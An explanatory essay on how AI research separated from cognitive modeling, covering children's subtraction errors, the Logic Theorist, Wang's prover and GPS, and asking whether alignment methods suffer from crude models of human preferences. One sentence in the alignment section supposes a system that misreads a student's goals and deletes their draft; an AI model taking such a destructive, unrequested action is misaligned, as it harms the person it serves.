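# How artificial intelligence separated from cognitive modeling, and whether AI alignment lost by it

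## Cognitive models, performance systems and alignment

Cognitive modeling means writing a program or equation that describes how people carry out a mental task, then checking its results against what people do. Most artificial intelligence research aims instead to build systems that do tasks well. In the 1950s a small group of researchers pursued both aims with the same programs, but the two later separated, and cognitive modeling became a specialty of psychology. AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend or in line with human values, came much later and developed mostly among machine learning researchers. Yet alignment is partly about what people want and how their choices and words reveal it. This raises the question of whether the field started out with poor ideas about people, and whether those ideas have held it back.

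### Two programs that subtract

A pocket calculator is a performance system, meaning that its makers judge it only by how well it does its task, regardless of how closely it resembles people. Given 81 − 38, it returns 43. If an engineer found a faster circuit, nobody would object that children don't subtract that way.

A program might compute 81 − 38 by taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, regardless of which is on top. It gets 8 − 1 = 7 and then 8 − 3 = 5, so it returns 57. The program is useless as a calculator, but it may describe exactly how a particular child subtracts. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, list this error among dozens that they and their colleagues found in schoolchildren's work. Such a program is a cognitive model, a precise account of how people carry out a task, usually in the form of a program or equation. Researchers test cognitive models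 against human data, including errors and timing.

Brown and VanLehn derived wrong answers from the correct procedure rather than writing a wrong program for each one. They set out the procedure as rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that", then deleted a rule. Suppose the missing rule is the one for borrowing when the top digit is too small. In the units column of 81 − 38, the program has to take 8 from 1, which its subtraction step does not allow. They argued that a child improvises a repair at this point, where a typical computer program would stop. If the child swaps the two digits, the answer is 57. If the child reasons that someone with one apple who loses eight has none left, the units digit is 0 and the answer is 50. Some children give up on the problem. One missing rule can therefore produce several errors, depending on the repair.

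Brown and VanLehn attributed one of these faulty procedures to a child only if it predicted the wrong digits the child wrote across a whole test, not just which problems the child missed. Their theory also had to generate the errors children make without generating ones so absurd that no child would make them. It did not fully succeed, because a filter that ruled out one absurd procedure also ruled out a real one, in which the child leaves the column blank.

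Young and O'Shea (1981), in *Errors in Children's Subtraction*, used a simpler scheme, leaving out rules or adding rules from other kinds of arithmetic. They compared their program with over 1,500 problems done by ten-year-olds, and it accounted for about two-thirds of the errors that did not come from misremembered number facts. That is impressive, but it leaves about a third of these errors unexplained, even though subtraction is about as narrow a part of human thought as one could pick.

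Cognitive models can produce correct answers as well as errors. *Errors in Childrens Subtraction* (du Boulay, 1985), a teaching file built around the Young and O'Shea program, traces the program through 74 − 28 with all its rules in place. The program compares the 4 and the 8 and determines that it must borrow. It changes the 7 to a 6 and the 4 to a 14, writes 6, moves left and writes 4. The answer is 46, the same as the calculator's. Without the rule that triggers borrowing, the same program writes 54. A cognitive model differs from a performance system in the standard its makers hold it to, and the difference is most visible when a program makes errors. Allen Newell, one of the 1950s pioneers, drew this line between simulation and engineering.

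### Bounded rationality

Children doing subtraction are an easy case because everyone agrees on the right answer. For most decisions, the traditional standard was the choice of "economic man", an imaginary person who knows all the options, foresees their consequences and calculates which is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts that Herbert Simon proposed to replace him with a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power real organisms have. Bounded rationality is the view that people choose with limited time, knowledge and computing power, and so settle for an option that is good enough. For example, someone looking for a flat sets a few requirements and takes the first one that meets them, without ranking every flat in the city.

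The encyclopedia entry also separates descriptive theories, which explain or predict what people do, from normative theories, which set the standard for judging it. In its example, the axioms of arithmetic define what counts as a correct sum but do not describe how people add. The separation is incomplete because even a descriptive theory of arithmetic presumes that the person meant to do arithmetic.

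Suppose a machine is given only the child's answer, 57, and must help the child get what the child wants. If it assumes that people always produce the answer they are after, it will infer that the child wanted 57. It needs some model of how children subtract to infer instead that the child wanted the correct answer and made a common mistake.

### Where alignment depends on a model of people

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, define alignment as ensuring that AI systems reliably do what humans want. Since nobody can write out human values as a list of rules, they describe learning those values by asking people many questions and training a model on the answers, then optimizing the AI system to do well according to that model.

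Every such method contains a human model, meaning whatever the method assumes or learns about how people's wants and beliefs produce their choices, words or ratings. A human model need not be a cognitive model, and is often a single equation that nobody has tested against people doing the task in question. The usual one is the noisily rational model, which assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always.

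Alignment depends on a model of humans in at least three places, the first of which is inferring goals from behavior. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to use a person's actions to infer their reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions by how good they are. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and misses the deadline anyway. The student underestimated the work, as people tend to. But a system that attributed the behavior to a preference for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. It might even delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

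Ratings and instructions need interpreting too. Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of which answer is better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Taking each judgment at face value is itself a model of the human, and one that assumes a lot. Irving and Askell point out that people's answers can mislead because people have biases, may lack the knowledge a question demands (whether an injury amounts to malpractice can take both medicine and law), and face some questions too big for anyone to think through. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard training does not distinguish more reliable feedback from less reliable feedback, and proposes weighting each judgment by how rational the rater was likely to be at the time. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) draws more directly on bounded rationality and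 treats the rater as a communication channel of limited capacity, so that what the person wants reaches the machine only in compressed form. Instructions raise much the same issue, because a machine has to work out what someone meant from what they said.

Another problem is predicting what people will do alongside an AI system or in response to it. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, point out that people change their behavior according to what a machine does, so an engineer has to consider how people will interpret the machine as well as how it should interpret them. A driver who notices that automated cars always give way may start cutting in front of them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form their preferences partly through interaction with the system, so defining alignment as satisfying expressed preferences does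 not distinguish a system that respects people from one that has changed what they want.

### Two starting positions

Some researchers argue that alignment has neglected decades of work on human judgment. Psychologists have shown that people's choices shift with the wording of a question, that an irrelevant number can pull an estimate toward it, and that losses weigh more than equal gains. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that the noisily rational model misses these patterns because it treats all departures from the best choice as noise, when many are systematic. Random errors tend to average out as data accumulates, but a bias that everyone shares remains. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a 2026 workshop, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues say that the same biases distort the feedback developers use to train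 commercial AI systems, and they call cognitive science's small role so far a missed opportunity.

The opposing position is that learning from data makes hand-built theories of people unnecessary. Its best-known general statement is *The Bitter Lesson*, by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton argues that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built in their own understanding of the problem, which helped for a while, but then lost to general methods that used far more computation. He concludes that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering such complexity. The argument is appealing when applied to human biases, because no list of them is complete and readers can rarely predict from a list which bias will win out in a new situation.

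Sutton's examples, however, are all performance tasks. A chess program can ignore how people play and still win, but a system that has to work out what a person wants must take that person's habits of thought into account. A machine might learn those habits from data too, so the data-driven position could still be right, but the record in chess and Go can't show whether it is.

### What would have to be true

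For the split between AI and cognitive modeling to have cost alignment something, three things must all hold:

1. Alignment methods rest on a human model.
2. That model is worse than one cognitive science could supply.
3. A better model improves results.

The later cases serve as tests of these conditions, and a case that meets only two of them is not evidence of a cost.

The claim that alignment methods rest on a model of the human seems the easiest to accept. Even learning that model from data requires some assumption about people that comes from outside the data. Shah and colleagues tried to learn how a person plans instead of assuming it, and immediately met this problem. If the person could plan in any way at all, even unlimited data can't reveal their goal, because a different goal combined with a different planning error would explain the same behavior.

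It is much less clear whether cognitive science could supply a better model. Hardly anyone disputes that the current models are wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state that the real relationship between preferences and behavior is far more complex than any model then used to infer one from the other. But these models can be replaced only if a better one is available. Ho and Griffiths, both cognitive scientists, write that engineers ask them for the most up-to-date model of human behavior in a form they can plug in, and that they have to reply that none exists. Theories that apply everywhere, such as economic man, tend to be inaccurate, and the accurate accounts tend to cover one situation each.

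Ho and Griffiths also review direct comparisons of theory-based and data-driven models that predict which of two gambles people will choose. In a 2015 competition with 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, models by psychologists and economists generally beat off-the-shelf machine learning. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning did better. With a set of over 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing psychological theory. But a model built from a mixture of the classic theories matched the network and needed far less data to become accurate, so the result doesn't clearly support Sutton. The value of theory seems to depend on how much data there is, and nobody has 10,000 neat examples of most of the decisions that matter for alignment.

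Finally, a better human model has to make a difference to the outcome. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this mathematically and got a bad answer and a good one. The bad answer is that a human model can be as close as you like to the truth and still lead to a badly wrong reward function. Their proof, however, relies on a contrived person whose behavior departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data. The good answer requires that behavior respond to rewards in a fairly orderly way: someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because the chocolate got better. Then

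E[‖θ̃ − θ\*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · E[D(π\* ‖ π̃)]

Here θ\* stands for the numbers that define the true reward function and θ̃ for the inferred ones, so the left side is the average squared error in the inferred reward. On the right, D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the assumed behavior π̃ is from the person's real behavior π\*, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c is larger when behavior determines the reward more precisely. Halving the error in the human model halves the upper bound on the reward error, though a particular improvement to the model could still fail to reduce the error itself. In the paper's experiments, which included a lunar landing game with real human players, small errors in the human model did not produce large errors in the reward.

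The benefit of a more accurate human model can be lost to errors in computing with it. When Shah and colleagues tested their learned model of planning on simulated people with known biases in 2019, it sometimes inferred rewards better than a method that made a wrong assumption about how those people planned. But to learn the planning, they had to replace an exact planning algorithm with a neural network that imitated it, and the network's errors hurt performance far more than the better model of people helped. The size of that loss is probably a poor guide to today's networks, but a more faithful human model is still usually harder to compute with, and a crude one that runs exactly can still perform better.

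## The Logic Theorist and Hao Wang's faster program

The Logic Theorist, or LT, was a program that proved theorems in elementary logic. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote it in 1955 and 1956, and many people regard it as the first artificial intelligence program. They also offered it as a theory of how people solve problems. Within a few years the logician Hao Wang had written a program that proved the same theorems far faster and was not designed to work as people do. Together, the two programs are an early test of whether a program needs human-like methods to do well, and whether a program that does well is evidence about how people think.

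### RAND and Carnegie

Simon, a political scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, came to computers after years of studying how managers and officials make decisions. His idea of bounded rationality was part of that work. The mathematics of the time was little use for describing a manager who follows rules of thumb and splits a job into parts.

Newell worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica with close ties to the US Air Force. He helped study air-defense crews by having them run a simulated radar station, and he wrote a program that printed its maps. Simon, who consulted for RAND, watched the printer build a map out of letters and punctuation marks. It struck him that if a machine made for arithmetic could handle marks that stood for places, it might also handle the symbols in a person's reasoning. Newell's decisive moment came in 1954, when the computer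 scientist Oliver Selfridge visited RAND to describe a program that recognized patterns. Newell saw how simple steps could combine into complicated behavior, and soon started on a chess program. Shaw, a RAND programmer, had a more practical motive. He later said he saw AI as a way past the limits of operations research, which used mathematics to plan military and business operations but could only deal with well-specified problems.

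Popular histories of AI leave out operations research almost entirely, although RAND was a leading center for it and Simon himself traced AI back nearly to the beginnings of operations research. They tend to present AI as the fulfilment of an old dream of building artificial minds, with its turning point at the workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, where the field got its name. Newell and Simon wanted to address the ill-defined decisions that generals and chief executives make. A client facing such a decision might want a program that reproduced an expert's thinking, or might just want help with the work, and researchers in the new field benefited from not saying too clearly which they were offering. Operations research probably explains the setting and the ambition better than it explains the psychology, since nobody at RAND needed the theory of how students prove theorems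 that Newell, Shaw and Simon published in a psychology journal.

Moews and Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, recount that Newell and Simon's group settled on geometry problems in October 1955, then switched to logic because geometry would also have required simulating diagrams and eyesight. In January 1956 Simon told a class that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. No computer could run the program yet, so Simon handed cards to his wife, his children and some graduate students, and each of them acted as one part of it. That August, the program produced its first proof on an actual computer, RAND's JOHNNIAC.

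In between, the group had to invent a programming language, because no existing one suited reasoning with symbols. Their language stored data as lists of symbols that could grow and change as the program ran, which made LT possible but also very hard to debug. In an interview that *Executable Archaeology* (Shrager, 2026) draws on, Shaw said the worst stage came after the program had stopped crashing. It then did things that looked more or less reasonable, and the programmers couldn't tell whether its behavior came from its strategy or from a mistake in the code. Shrager also notes that Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which was of the same general kind, was a couple of years older than LT. But Samuel set out to build a checkers player, while Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted to model human thought.

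### How LT searched for a proof

LT took its problems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived logic and mathematics from a few axioms. One of the axioms is "(p or p) implies p", where p can be any statement. A proof is a series of statements, each of which is an axiom, a theorem already proved, or a statement that follows from earlier ones by the rules of inference. The rules only determine which steps are allowed, and there are far too many to try them all.

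LT therefore worked backward from the theorem it had to prove. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, describe its methods, which it tried in this order:

- **Substitution.** LT looked for an axiom or stored theorem that would turn into the target if other expressions replaced its variables. It could also swap a connective for its definition, since "A implies B" is by definition "not-A or B".
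- **Detachment.** To prove B, LT looked for a stored theorem of the form "A implies B". Proving A then became the new problem.
- **Chaining.** To prove "a implies c", LT looked for a stored "a implies b" and took "b implies c" as the new problem. It could also start from the other end, with a stored "b implies c", and take "a implies b" as the new problem.

Suppose LT has to prove "p implies p" and already has the theorem "p implies (p or p)" in memory. Substitution fails because no stored theorem has the right shape. Detachment finds "p implies (p implies p)", which would complete the proof if LT could prove p, but it can't, because p stands for any statement, true or false. Chaining then finds "p implies (p or p)" and leaves "(p or p) implies p" to prove, which is an axiom, so the proof is complete.

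LT added each new problem to a list and could apply all its methods again there, so one theorem might grow into a large tree of subproblems. Heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing a solution, kept the tree manageable. Before trying a substitution, LT compared rough features of the target and each stored theorem, such as the number of different variables. Only about a tenth of the theorems passed this check. Working backward also saved effort within a single attempt. If the target is "r implies (r or r)" and the axiom is "p implies (q or p)", the first letter shows that r must replace p, so LT did not need to generate the alternatives.

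### The experiments

Newell and colleagues began by giving LT the axioms and the first 52 theorems of *Principia*'s second chapter, in the book's order. LT proved 38 of the theorems, storing each one for later use. About half the proofs took less than a minute and most of the others took one to five minutes, but a few took between 15 and 45. The time rose steeply with each extra step in the proof.

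They then cleared the proved theorems from LT's memory and had it try to prove theorem 2.12, "p implies not-not-p". LT had proved this theorem in about ten seconds in the first experiment, but this time it found no proof. In a third experiment, they stored one earlier theorem, 2.03, as a hint, and LT found a proof in fifteen minutes.

The logic shows why the stored theorems mattered so much. One of them, 2.11, is "p or not-p". Replacing p with not-p gives "not-p or not-not-p", which is 2.12 written out by definition, so the proof takes a single step. Theorem 2.03, that if p implies not-q then q implies not-p, is less direct. With suitable substitutions it reduces 2.12 to "not-p implies not-p", which still needs its own proof. The proof LT found with the hint had three steps.

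Accounts of the first experiment differ on which earlier theorems LT could use. According to the 1958 account, it could use only those it had proved. Moews and Shrager point out that in the group's 1957 report, LT could use every earlier theorem, whether or not it had proved it. If the 1957 version is right, some of the 38 proofs may have rested on theorems LT had not proved. The contrast over theorem 2.12 holds either way. Moews also repaired the code that the group published in 1956, which had previously been run only by hand. With every earlier theorem available, the repaired program proved 40 of the same 52 theorems. The total of 38 therefore looks about right for the method, although in 1956 Newell and Simon had expected from their hand simulations that LT would prove the whole chapter.

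### Whether a working program explains people

Newell and colleagues treated LT's success as their most important evidence that it resembled a human problem solver. Psychologists had found it mysterious how simple processes could combine to solve a hard problem, and LT was a completely specified set of simple processes that did so. No rival theory was specified well enough to check whether it could solve anything. The only other fully specified method they knew of was exhaustive search, and they estimated that their main version of it would take hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that LT proved in minutes. People can't be searching that way, so they must be doing something more selective, and LT was the only fully specified selective method that Newell and colleagues knew of.

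The argument rules out some theories, because a theory of how people do a task has to describe processes that can do it. Vague theories had escaped that test. But it is a weak test for a theory of people, since a pocket calculator would pass it for subtraction. The authors knew the standard objection that similar results don't imply similar processes. They replied that a theory shown to be sufficient still has strong support when its competitors can't be shown to be sufficient. The argument therefore weakens as soon as someone produces another method that also works.

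As further evidence, they noted that LT did better when its problems came in a helpful order, and that a hint could get it past a problem it had failed to solve. Both effects are easy to reproduce with people. LT also showed what psychologists call set, a readiness to respond in one way that can block a better response. LT took about 45 minutes on Theorem 2.48 when it had all the earlier theorems in memory, because it explored so many dead ends. With only the axioms and one useful theorem, it took 15 minutes. People who have learned a lot of methods can get stuck in the same way.

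This effect is more interesting because nobody had programmed it deliberately. But Newell, Shaw and Simon said they could hardly see how to avoid it, since any search has to examine some possibilities before others. Many programs unlike LT would show set for the same reason, so it is little evidence for LT in particular.

Newell, Shaw and Simon acknowledged that the largest gap in their work was that they had not fitted LT to human data. They had built it to prove theorems and chosen its basic operations for convenience, and they expected many details not to match what people do. In principle, LT could be used to predict which theorems a person would find hard and roughly how the solving times would compare, but the available human data were too imprecise to test those predictions. The LT paper does not compare the program's steps with those of even one person working on the same theorems,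 and it has no test like Brown and VanLehn's later digit-by-digit one.

### Wang's reply

In the summer of 1958 Wang wrote three programs at IBM's research laboratory in Poughkeepsie, New York, and ran them on an IBM 704 computer. Wang (1960) reported in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* that the first program had proved all the theorems (more than 200) in the first five chapters of *Principia*. The run took about 37 minutes, but most of that was spent reading in the problems and printing the proofs. The proving took less than 3 minutes.

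| | LT on JOHNNIAC | Wang's program on an IBM 704 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 2.45 | proved in 12 minutes | proved in about 3 seconds |
| Theorem 2.31 | gave up after 23 minutes | proved in about 6 seconds |
| First 52 theorems of chapter 2 | proved 38 | proved all 52 in under 5 minutes |

Detachment makes a search hard because, to prove B, you need to find some A for which both A and "A implies B" are theorems, and there is no limit on how long or strange A might be. In the 1930s, the logicians Jacques Herbrand and Gerhard Gentzen showed how to prove theorems without detachment. In the system that Wang built from their ideas, every line of a proof consists of pieces of the theorem itself, so the program only has to search among those pieces.

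Each line has an arrow in it and means that if everything to the left of the arrow is true, then at least one thing to the right is true. The program finds the first connective (such as "not" or "or") and applies the one rule that removes it. Theorem 2.45 states that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false. With ~ for "not" and ∨ for "or", the proof runs:

1. ~(P ∨ Q) → ~P
2. → ~P, P ∨ Q
3. P → P ∨ Q
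4. P → P, Q

Line 1 is the theorem, with the arrow in place of "implies". The first connective is the "not" on the left. Its rule drops the "not" and moves what remains across the arrow, which gives line 2. The first connective is now the "not" in front of P on the right, so P moves to the left in the same way, which gives line 3. An "or" on the right becomes a comma, since a comma there means "at least one of these", and this gives line 4. No connectives are left. P is on both sides of the arrow, so the line can't be false, and the theorem is proved.

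The same procedure detects statements that aren't theorems. In "(P or Q) implies P", for example, the "or" on the left splits the line in two, because the conclusion has to follow in either case. The first line, P → P, holds because P is on both sides. The second, Q → P, has no letter on both sides, so making Q true and P false gives a counterexample. Each rule removes a connective and a statement has a finite number of them, so for this part of logic the program always finishes with a proof or a disproof, whereas LT could only stop without an answer when it didn't find a proof.

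A proof of 2.45 in the style of *Principia* looks different. Theorem 2.16 says that if p implies q, then not-q implies not-p. Substituting "p or q" for q gives the statement that if p implies "p or q", then not-(p or q) implies not-p. Theorem 2.2 says that p does imply "p or q", so by detachment not-(p or q) implies not-p, which is 2.45. The proof is short, but finding it requires thinking of using 2.16.

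### How fair the comparison was

Wang compared his program with the Logic Theorist, though he admitted that people would call the comparison unfair. "There is no need to kill a chicken with a butcher's knife," he wrote, and added that Newell, Shaw and Simon had failed to kill the chicken even with the knife. He was especially annoyed by their estimate that an algorithm would take thousands of years, because he thought they had made heuristics look good by choosing a very inefficient algorithm for comparison.

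The difference in computers explains only part of the difference in speed. LT ran on JOHNNIAC, which carried out about 15,000 operations a second. JOHNNIAC also had to interpret the group's special language as it went, which slowed LT further. LT's 12 minutes was 240 times as long as Wang's 3 seconds, and the IBM 704 that Wang used was faster than JOHNNIAC but nowhere near 240 times as fast. Hardware also can't explain why Wang's method is certain to reach an answer on all 52 theorems.

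A better objection is that the programs had different jobs. The logician Martin Davis, who also worked on theorem proving by machine, made this point in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?* (2011). He observed that Wang's program received only the statements of the theorems and did not try to prove them in Whitehead and Russell's style, whereas LT produced proofs of that kind from the axioms. Newell, Shaw and Simon had rejected truth tables, the textbook method of checking a statement for every combination of true and false, arguing that a table isn't a proof in *Principia*'s sense. Wang replied that his program did print a proof, and that he couldn't see why it was less acceptable than theirs. That seems right if the aim is to establish that the theorems are true, but his program doesn't address how someone finds a proof by detachment from earlier results.

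Proofs produced by Wang's method can double in length with each added connective. A complete proof of one statement containing "if and only if" thirteen times ran to about 16,000 lines. The theorems in *Principia* are short enough for this not to matter. Wang accepted that selective strategies would have a place in harder parts of mathematics, where no general procedure exists or none is efficient, but he objected to demonstrating them on a problem that logicians already knew how to solve.

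### What the faster program refuted

When Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, they firmly believed that a practicable program was possible "only if it used many of the processes that humans use". Wang showed that this was false for elementary logic. He designed a practicable program from results about formal proofs, without considering how people find them.

Wang's program also weakened the argument from LT's success, which depended on there being no other method that could do the job in reasonable time. After 1960 nobody could infer from LT's 38 proofs alone that people work the way LT does, because a very different set of processes could prove the same theorems and more.

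Wang's faster program doesn't show that people reason differently from LT, and Wang never claimed to describe anyone's thinking. To settle the question, someone had to watch people doing logic problems and compare their steps with a program's. Newell and Simon's group had already begun such experiments, which led to their next program, the General Problem Solver.

Wang's program beat LT with less computing because it used expert knowledge of logic, rather than of how logicians reason. The result looks like an early case of Sutton's bitter lesson, except that the winning methods in Sutton's examples relied on heavy computation.

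### Newell's list of disputes

In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1982) reviewed the field's history through more than thirty disputes, giving rough dates and a consequence for each. He warned readers that he had been a partisan in some of them. He discussed Wang under "heuristics versus algorithms", a dispute he dated from 1955 to 1965 and blamed for isolating AI within computer science. To most programmers, giving a machine half-analyzed rules of thumb seemed odd or even frivolous when a proper analysis of the problem was possible. According to Newell, AI researchers defended LT against Wang by saying that they wanted to learn how people would solve such problems. That was a fair defense of LT as psychology, but it also meant that LT no longer had to be the better theorem prover, as it would if it were judged on performance.

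Newell listed the dispute closest to the later split as "simulation versus engineering analysis". He dated it from 1955, gave no end date, and noted that it divides AI. One side wanted to make machines intelligent by simulating human intelligence, and the other, the engineers, by analyzing the task. The engineers liked to say that nobody builds a flying machine by simulating the flight of birds. Most simulators thought casual observation and a little introspection were enough, and looked to people for good ideas rather than detail. Only a few, usually with ties to psychology, thought researchers should examine experimental data.

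Psychology was moving away from AI at the same time. In another entry, dated 1965 to 1975, Newell described how psychologists made memory their central subject while AI stayed with problem solving, the area where it had influenced psychology most.

Still, Newell could not recall the question of simulation versus engineering ever causing a crisis or a change of direction in AI. Researchers picked a side early, probably for the same reasons that some people go into engineering and others into the social sciences, and stayed on it. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, joked in 1974 that Newell and Simon had always pretended to be interested in how humans work, while his own group pretended not to care. Newell thought the main effect was that each side understood only superficially how the other worked.

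## The General Problem Solver and the study of people thinking aloud

Newell and Simon studied how people solve logic problems by asking students to say whatever passed through their minds as they worked. Researchers use the transcript of such a session, called a thinking-aloud protocol, as data about the steps a person takes. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) recount in *In Pursuit of Mind* that the protocols did not fit the Logic Theorist well. The students compared what they had with what they wanted, then picked a rule because it would bring the two closer together. In 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon started work on the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program meant to do the same. They wanted a single program to model people on many kinds of problem, so they kept the problem-solving method separate from the description of any particular task.

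### Means-ends analysis

To use GPS, a programmer described a starting state, a goal and a set of operators, the actions that turn one state into another. The program then repeated a cycle called means-ends analysis:

1. Compare the present state with the goal and find the most important difference.
2. Look up an operator that reduces that kind of difference.
3. Apply the operator. If something prevents this, make removing the obstacle a new goal and start the cycle again on that.

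Laird and Rosenbloom give the example of someone in an office in Pittsburgh who wants to be in an office in California. The biggest difference is a distance of more than 2,000 miles, which a flight would reduce. The traveler can't board a plane yet because they are far from the airport and have no ticket. GPS would keep the flight as its plan and set the subgoals of reaching the airport and buying a ticket. Reaching the airport might require a car, so GPS would then set the subgoal of walking to the car.

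The Logic Theorist also created subproblems, but it tried its methods in a fixed order, whereas GPS chose an operator based on how the current state differed from the goal.

### A student and the program on the same problem

In a 1961 paper, *GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought*, Newell and Simon set part of an engineering student's protocol beside the program's record of its own steps. The student treated logic as a game of rewriting strings of symbols by twelve rules. He had to turn the first line below into the second, where ⊃ is "implies", · is "and" and ~ is "not":

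(R ⊃ ~P) · (~R ⊃ Q)

~(~Q · P)

Three of the rules matter here. Rule 8 keeps one half of an "and" statement and drops the other. Rule 6 converts between "A implies B" and "not-A or B". Rule 7 merges "(A or B) and (A or C)" into "A or (B and C)", so it needs the same A in both halves.

| The student | GPS |
|---|---|
| Thinks of using rule 8 to drop one half, but decides against it because he would lose the P or the Q | Uses rule 8 to keep the left half, finds that Q is missing and gives up; does the same with the right half, where P is missing |
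| Wants to get rid of the "implies" signs, and asks for rule 6 on both halves in the hope of using rule 7 | Tries rule 7, finds that it needs "or", and uses rule 6 on the left half and then on the right |
| Sees that rule 7 almost fits, but one R needs a "not" | Finds the same difference |
| Decides he should have used rule 6 on the left half only, and goes back to correct the step | Uses rule 6 on the right half again, which restores the "implies" |
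| Finds that the "implies" now blocks rule 7, and says he is lost | Finds the same obstacle and runs out of things to try |

The student and the program went through the same rules in the same order and got stuck in the same place. The problem has a short solution that uses rule 8 to extract both halves as separate lines. The first half can be turned around to read "P implies not-R". Combined with the second half, "not-R implies Q", it gives "P implies Q", which can be rewritten as the target. The student and the program had both rejected rule 8 at the start because it seemed to remove a letter they needed. As with the children's subtraction, a shared mistake is better evidence of a shared process than a shared right answer.

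But the student dealt with the two halves together, while GPS took them one at a time. He may have considered them separately and mentioned only the result, but his correction is harder to explain away. He seems to have noticed that using rule 6 a second time would undo the first, so he went back and changed the earlier step. Newell and Simon acknowledged that nothing in GPS corresponded to this.

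In other protocols, according to Laird and Rosenbloom, students sometimes ignored the details of a rule, sketched a short plan and then filled it in, which the original GPS did not do. Newell and Simon responded with a version called Planning GPS, which solved a simplified problem completely before turning to the full one. People moved between the sketch and the details much more freely than the program did.

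### From one transcript to a method

In 1972 Newell and Simon published *Human Problem Solving*, a 920-page book about people doing logic, chess and cryptarithmetic. In cryptarithmetic, each letter stands for a digit, and the solver has to find the digits that make a sum such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT correct, given that D is 5. Ohlsson (2012) describes their method in four steps in *The Problems with Problem Solving*. He learned the method at Carnegie Mellon University, formerly the Carnegie Institute of Technology.

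The researcher first uses the person's remarks to work out their problem space, which is how they represent the situation, the goal and the possible moves. One person may think only of assigning digits to letters, while another may make the puzzle easier by also tracking carries and which numbers must be odd.

Next, the researcher translates the remarks into a path through that space. In a protocol that Laird and Rosenbloom reproduce, the solver concludes that T is 0, because 5 + 5 is 10. He then considers R = 7, which he takes to mean that L is 3 and G is 1 or 2, depending on a carry.

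The third step is to explain the path. For each kind of move the person makes, the researcher looks for what is common to the situations in which it occurs and writes an if-then rule, such as "if you know both digits in a column, add them". Finally, the researcher runs the rules as a program and compares its moves with the person's.

Newell and Simon called these rules productions. In a production system, the program keeps a short list of facts about the present situation, and any rule whose "if" part matches the list can act and change it. Newell later told Laird that he got the idea of programming this way from analyzing protocols. Psychology was still contributing directly to AI at that point. Edward Feigenbaum and Bruce Buchanan heard Newell lecture on production systems in 1967 and used productions to store chemists' knowledge in DENDRAL, the forerunner of the expert systems that companies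 later bought.

### Objections to the method

Psychologists had distrusted introspection since the early twentieth century, and there was good evidence against people's accounts of their own thinking. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason. Simon and the psychologist Anders Ericsson replied that a thinking-aloud protocol doesn't ask for reasons. People only have to say what is in their short-term memory while it is there, and the researcher does the explaining. That is a good answer for cryptarithmetic, where the intermediate results are things like "T is 0", but a weaker one for steps that never reach awareness, which the researcher has to guess.

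Critics could also object that anyone can make a program match a transcript by adding rules until it does. In *Human Problem Solving*, a 1971 article drawn from the last chapter of the book, Simon and Newell were open about revising their programs to fit. Their strategy was to compare a program with a person, modify it, and then move on to more tasks while reusing the same elementary processes. They also planned to check those processes against standard laboratory experiments on memory. They argued that a theory written as a program can't contain anything mysterious, since a program with magical instructions won't run, but they granted that a working program may still be wrong about people.

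The best protection against fitting the program after the fact was therefore to try it on new tasks, and GPS did not do well as a model of human thinking. Ohlsson describes James Greeno's 1974 study of a puzzle in which hobbits and orcs must cross a river in a small boat, and the orcs must never outnumber the hobbits. Greeno found that people solved it in short runs of forward moves, without the stack of subgoals that GPS would build. GPS was also less general than its name, because a programmer had to write a new table of which operators reduce which differences for each kind of task.

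The objection that studies used too few subjects did the most damage in practice. The analysis of one 20-minute protocol for DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT fills 95 pages of the book, and Ohlsson once needed 46 pages to analyze four minutes of talk. He estimates that a single solution could take 10 to 30 hours to analyze, and says sensible supervisors steered their students away from the method.

Worse, the results didn't produce a general finding, because people solve the same problem by different methods, which a researcher can't average. Given a puzzle about the order of colored blocks in a stack, for example, some people picture the whole stack and others eliminate the possible answers one by one.

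Simon and Newell answered that they expected only a few features to be the same in everyone: people do one thing at a time, hold about seven symbols in short-term memory, and need 5 or 10 seconds to store a new one in long-term memory. Because people adapt to the task they face, most of their behavior reflects the task. So two very different protocols could both fit the theory.

This reply preserves the theory but means that researchers can learn much less from protocols. Ohlsson concludes that matching programs to individual people's moves was overfitting, and he knows of nobody who has published such an analysis recently. Researchers still record people thinking aloud, but they usually sort the remarks into categories and count them, which discards the order that Newell and Simon cared about most.

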